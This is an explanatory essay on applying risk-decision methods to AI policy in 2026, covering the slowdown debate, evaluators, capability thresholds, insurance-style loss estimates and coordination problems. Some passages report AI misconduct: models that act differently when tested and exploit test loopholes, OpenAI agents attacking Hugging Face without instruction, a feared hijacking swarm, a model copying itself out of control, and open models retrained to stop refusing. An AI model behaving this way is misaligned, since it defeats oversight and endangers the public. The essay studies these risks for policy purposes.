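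An example with invented numbers shows when this holds. Suppose a country has listed ten dangers, each with a 5 per cent chance over a decade of causing a loss of 100. Protection against any one of them costs 4 and prevents 90 per cent of its harm. General capacity costs 15 and halves the harm from all ten. Protecting against every danger separately costs 40 and saves 45 on average, a net gain of 5. The general capacity saves 25 on average, a net gain of 10. If there are ten similar dangers that nobody has listed, the general capacity saves 50, while the separate protections still save 45. But if one listed danger has a 50 per cent chance, protecting against it specifically costs 4 and saves 45. Wildavsky accepted this, and favoured anticipation where people understand a danger well and can expect it with some confidence.

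Covid-19 mostly supports him. Hallett found that British health and social care were already running close to or beyond capacity before the pandemic, and spare capacity would have helped whichever disease arrived. But resilience still requires specific capabilities. A national testing system has more general uses than a stockpile of influenza drugs, but it is useless in a flood, and somebody had to anticipate pandemics as a class to build it. Learning from mistakes also harms people, and they are often not the ones who benefit from the lessons.

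The argument for general capacity doesn't hold when a society can't recover from the first failure. It halved the losses in the example because people were still there to use it. If a disaster kills everyone, nobody is left to use that capacity or learn from the mistake, so prevention is the only protection, however poor the forecasts. By contrast, most people would survive a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, even though they probably couldn't reverse it for centuries. Food reserves and spare energy would be more useful after the collapse than before it.

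## Applying these methods to AI policy

Governments don't know whether anyone would survive the worst AI accident, or how soon a serious one might happen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem they face the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Officials who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

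Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report, which recommends no particular policy. One of its findings is that AI models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and that they exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release. This makes waiting less attractive than it was for the town with the sea wall, where measuring the sea level didn't change it.

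The dilemma is easier because governments have options between one huge intervention and none. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that some policies would make people meaningfully safer with little harm to innovation, and that governments should adopt those aggressively. It calls this strategy "radical optionality" because it aims to keep democratic governments able to make good decisions about AI later. A government with no inspectors and no legal power to intervene cannot act quickly.

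### The 2026 argument over slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. The second was that a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to.

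Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators the same sort of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wasn't proposing to halt training, but he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on making models behave as intended.

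He also thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. As with the untested chemical, delay is worthwhile only if somebody learns from it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public.

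In *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a column published in The Irish Times, Martin Wolf of the Financial Times supports slowing AI development. He argues that this is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. He takes seriously the suspicion that AI companies want to save money on an expensive race, form a cartel or head off outside regulation. But he says that governments rightly regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear power stations, and that competition between companies and countries really is the main obstacle to a more careful approach. He guessed that nothing much would happen.

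President Trump refused to slow down AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). At the end of September, he and six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

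By December, the companies in the accord had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. So the American government has taken some action, but it relies on companies to hire the people who check them. Gabriel Weil objects in AI Frontiers that letting developers pick their own auditors creates a conflict of interest. He would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would have their own money at stake when they judged the risk.

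At the end of November Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines possible legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of self-improvement and of AI progress generally. He still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He would consider making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

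The length of the wait affects how many models a company can produce. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days and can't begin work on the next until the wait is over. A wait of 14 days lengthens the cycle by 12 per cent, so the company produces about 2.7 models a year instead of 3. A wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens it by 50 to 75 per cent, which cuts the number to about 2 or fewer. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

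Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial" and reports that over 100 staff are moving to safety work. Six weeks is a long time for a company in a close race, but much less than the year or two he had hoped in September to gain.

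Some critics think all this is far too weak. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Others think the case for any slowdown rests on how frightening the disaster sounds.

### Is severity standing in for evidence?

Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the use of unreliable extinction forecasts to justify restrictions. The argument of September 2026 is less open to this criticism because it starts from real incidents, in which agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack. But the step from a low-cost incident to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within a year has no comparable evidence behind it and is Amodei's own judgement.

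The break-even test shows how much depends on that step. Suppose the attack he describes would cost $300 billion. If embedded evaluators cost $300 million and remove a tenth of the risk, they are worth having when the chance of such an attack is above 1 per cent. If a slowdown costs $30 billion and removes half of the risk, the chance has to be above 20 per cent. (The costs and reductions are invented. As with Jones's spending estimates, nobody knows how much risk the measures would remove.)

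Wolf writes that we needn't fear extinction to justify acting, because rogue agents taking over large parts of the internet would be bad enough. On these figures, that threat justifies the evaluators, but it is doubtful that it justifies the slowdown. Anyone who wants an expensive slowdown has to argue either that a very costly attack is quite likely or that a loss much worse than $300 billion is possible. The critics' complaint is strongest against the second argument, because forecasters are worst at estimating the chance of the much larger loss.

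This doesn't mean governments should do nothing until the evidence improves. But a measure that passes the test for a $300 billion loss relies far less on speculation than one that passes only if everyone might die.

### Five measures in five futures

A government unsure of the probabilities can still ask where each measure would fail, as the partners in the Colorado study did. The table below shows how five measures might fare in five futures. The first three come from Bengio and colleagues, who think that AI progress up to 2030 might plausibly level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. In the fourth, somebody misuses an *open model*. The developer of such a model has published its *weights*, the numbers that make it work, so anybody can download and run it. In the fifth, a rival state refuses to cooperate.

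| Measure | Progress levels off | Steady progress | Rapid self-improvement | Misuse of open models | Rival refuses to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new action | Good | Partial | Fails | Fails | Partial |
| Incident reporting and outside evaluators | Good | Good | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Capability thresholds tied to safeguards | Good | Good | Partial | Fails | Partial |
| Stronger cyber and biological defences | Good | Good | Partial | Good | Good |
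| Coordinated slowdown | Fails | Partial | Good | Partial | Fails |

"Good" means the measure would clearly reduce the danger, or would have only small downsides if there turned out to be little danger. "Fails" means it would do almost nothing about the main danger in that future, or its downsides would far outweigh its benefits.

The author chose the measures and futures, set the standard for "good" and assigned all 25 grades in the table by judgement, without a validated simulation. Robust Decision Making would need a model of how safety rules affect harm, and nobody has a reliable one for AI. The futures can also occur together, and counting the good grades in each row would treat the futures as equally likely.

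**No new action** gets its best grade if progress levels off, and even that grade is generous. In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published a *pre-mortem* of a major terrorist attack using AI, an exercise in which people imagine that a disaster has happened and work out how. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote it, says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are already far better than people at persistent cyberattacks. Those abilities would still spread even if AI stopped improving tomorrow.

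**Incident reporting and outside evaluators** are cheap and produce evidence that the other measures need. But they only work where there is access, and an evaluator inside an American company can't see what a rival state is building or what someone does with a downloaded model. Even inside the companies, access may be less than promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that evaluators aren't getting the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI announced, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

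A company that sets **capability thresholds** says in advance that if a model can do some dangerous thing, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will add certain safeguards before going further. Twelve companies published or updated policies of this general kind in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Thresholds suit steady progress because testers can keep up with it. With rapid self-improvement, a model might pass two thresholds between rounds of tests.

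Thresholds are least effective for open models. Casper says that retraining an open model to remove its safeguards costs hundreds to a few thousand dollars, and that Hugging Face hosts around 15,000 models that users have altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. A threshold would help only if it stopped the developer from publishing the weights at all, and it would have to bind developers in every country.

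**Cyber and biological defences** do well on the most criteria. Hackers and pandemics existed before AI, so the money isn't wasted if AI progress stops, and the defences don't depend on rivals' agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this approach. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that governments should build resilience and reduce uncertainty through measures such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and help for defenders who want to use AI. They distrust attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because these create single points of failure.

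However, Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience programme also favours competition and open models, which they accept could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever appeared. The full programme therefore relies on rapid self-improvement not happening, though the part that strengthens defences doesn't depend on this.

Defences can also arrive too late. Casper says open models stay about six months behind closed ones, and in October he thought an open model with the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 might appear by around Christmas. Suppose a hospital network needs a year to replace its vulnerable software. If it starts when the first closed model shows a dangerous ability, it will be exposed for about six months after an open model catches up. To avoid that, it has to start at least six months before the closed model shows the ability, so it has to rely on a forecast.

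**A coordinated slowdown** is the only measure with a good grade for rapid self-improvement, because it directly reduces the speed. The grade depends on the companies agreeing in time and using the delay well. If progress was about to level off anyway, a slowdown delays the benefits of AI and achieves very little. It also slows open models only if their developers learn from the leading companies' products; otherwise, open models catch up sooner.

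A slowdown fails if a major rival won't join. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei does want to keep advanced chips out of China while seeking its cooperation. The US and Chinese governments have taken a first step by setting up a hotline for AI incidents. Felix Choussat argues in AI Frontiers that they could verify a slowdown with existing technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, but neither government has agreed to that.

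No measure works well in every future. Evaluators, thresholds and defences together cover most of the futures in the table, but they are weakest if AI rapidly improves itself. If a rival also refuses to cooperate, nothing on the list works well. A government could prepare for a slowdown without starting one by passing the necessary competition law, training inspectors and negotiating methods of verification. London does something similar when it secures land for a barrier it may build later.

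Readers who disagree with the grades can see what would change. Someone who thinks rapid self-improvement is impossible can ignore that column, which leaves the slowdown with no good grades. Someone who thinks it has begun, as Amodei does, will give that column the most weight.

### Delaying the uses that are hard to undo

A government can also slow the *use* of AI instead of its development. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a new technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be dangerous. In the model, society learns about the danger over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as evidence of its safety builds up. Without regulation, companies adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all the harm.

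An example shows why the pace of adoption should differ between sectors. Suppose an AI system would save a translation agency €10 million a year for two years, and a power company the same amount. There is a 10 per cent chance that the system has a hidden fault, which engineers will discover during the first year whether or not anyone is using it. If the system is faulty, it brings savings only in that year.

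The agency can switch back, and a fault would cost it €20 million. Adopting the system at once is worth €17 million on average (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 20)), while waiting a year is worth €9 million. The power company can't easily switch back, and a fault would cost it €200 million. Adopting at once would lose it €1 million on average, so it should wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if harm grows in proportion to productivity gains, faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly. This goes against the common view that delay becomes harder to justify as AI gets more powerful.

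Their result concerns only adoption. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, before any hospital or power company had to decide whether to use them, so rules about adoption don't prevent accidents like that.

### Asking insurers what a disaster would cost

To apply the break-even test, a government needs an estimate of the loss. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose estimating it the way the United States estimates losses from terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government agreed to pay most of insurers' losses above a certain threshold from a terrorist attack. Since 2016, the Treasury has run a "data call", in which it describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers how much they would lose.

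In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while others launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the crash coordinates and tells them to assume that the cloud service returns within a week. All but the smallest relevant insurers have to take part, and at least 90 per cent respond. Losses in one modelled attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion. The programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

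A similar exercise for AI would be useful because it would replace a guess about *L* with an estimate that people could check. If an AI disaster would cost $240 billion, a measure that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk is worth its cost when the yearly chance of disaster is above about 0.8 per cent. Officials would still need other sources for that chance and for the size of the reduction.

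Carpenter and colleagues admit that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off other catastrophes, so the exercise might have to grow until it looked little like the original. They reply that insurers already study the kind of harm a bioweapon or cyberattack would cause, whether or not AI is involved. They add that in 2001 people thought terrorism was uninsurable too.

They also expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less emphasis to the least plausible disasters. That seems doubtful, because insurers answering the data call must assume that the attack happens and estimate only its cost, so their answers wouldn't show whether the scenario was plausible. Insurers would also leave out much of the loss, since they have no reason to count uninsured damage. The method suits disasters like the attack on the internet that Amodei describes, but is of little use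 for extinction.

### Acting early and planning the response

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) give a reason for acting before such estimates are ready. They treat AI as a *complex system*, in which many parts interact and small faults can spread and cause disproportionate damage. For instance, a flaw in one widely used model can appear in every product built on it.

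In such systems, they argue, the case for strong intervention may weaken over time, even as the evidence improves. Closing a border, for example, works best before a disease has crossed it. If waiting a year cuts the share of the risk that a rule can remove by 90%, the break-even probability rises tenfold. The government gains from waiting only if the new evidence raises its estimate of the risk's probability more than tenfold, or keeps it from adopting a rule it would have regretted.

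Kolt and colleagues also want rules that can reach very many users at once, which may mean using automated systems to oversee AI where human inspectors are too slow. And they want rules that change as evidence arrives. Existing rules can be changed, but they don't specify what evidence would lead to a change. It is unclear, for example, what evidence would lead the European Union to add a use of AI to its high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, because very detailed rules can't anticipate everything. But a rule that doesn't specify such evidence can be changed for any reason. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, little more than a year after Biden signed it.

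Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes making the triggers more explicit. He argues that AI companies' policies concentrate on preventing accidents and include little about what anyone will do when prevention fails. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's control without becoming more capable, and no policy sets out who should then do what, a gap similar to the one Britain's pandemic planners left.

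He proposes a public *Scenario Response Registry*. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating what they would do in each scenario, what would trigger those actions and what resources they would commit. The registry would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was reached.

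Without a penalty of that kind, the plans could be empty promises. Filing them would still be useful, because it could reveal before an emergency that two companies both plan to ask the same cloud provider for help.

### What doesn't carry over from flood defence

The Thames plan works partly because the sea rises slowly enough for the Environment Agency to allow thirty years to choose and build a barrier. In September 2026 Amodei thought that a dangerous swarm might be 6 to 12 months away. If he is right, a law that takes two years to pass will come too late. Governments can shorten the lead time by drafting emergency powers and hiring inspectors before they need them, and they will have lost fairly little if he is wrong.

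The sea also doesn't respond to what London builds, whereas attackers look for gaps in defences. Similarly, if an AI company slows down, its competitors may speed up. Suppose two companies face a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them 100. If both pause, the chance falls to 2 per cent and each loses 1 in delayed sales. If only one pauses, the chance falls to 4.5 per cent, and the company that pauses loses 2 in business while its rival gains 2.

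| | Other company pauses | Other company races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 6.5 |
| Race | 2.5 | 5 |

*Expected loss to a company from each choice.*

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. Knowing the other's plans doesn't change this, so they need a rule that binds them both. If a company that raced alone gained only 1 from its rival, however, its expected loss would be 3.5, and it would prefer to pause as long as it was sure the other would too. Mengesha suggests that transparency may be enough to improve coordination substantially, even without legal commitments. That holds in this second case but not in the first, which seems closer to the present AI market because tens of billions of dollars of revenue are at stake.

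This pressure can weaken a trigger, as it did in Anthropic's policy. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). There is a reasonable argument for the change. In the example above, a company that pauses alone raises its own expected loss from 5 to 6.5 and barely lowers the risk. And if the most careful company pauses, less careful ones take the lead.

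But a trigger that stops applying when competition is close fails when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the change was justified, as with the extended life of the Thames Barrier. Unlike an AI company, though, the Environment Agency doesn't risk losing customers to a competitor while it builds flood defences.

Anthropic's six-week delay in November shows that it may still slow down without a pledge. But other companies and governments can't plan around a decision that Anthropic is free to make differently next time. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". According to Common Dreams, his proposed law would set mandatory safety thresholds and let the government block models that it judged unsafe. Companies would then no longer decide for themselves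 when to hold back a model, and the same rules would bind all American competitors, but the problem of foreign competitors would remain.
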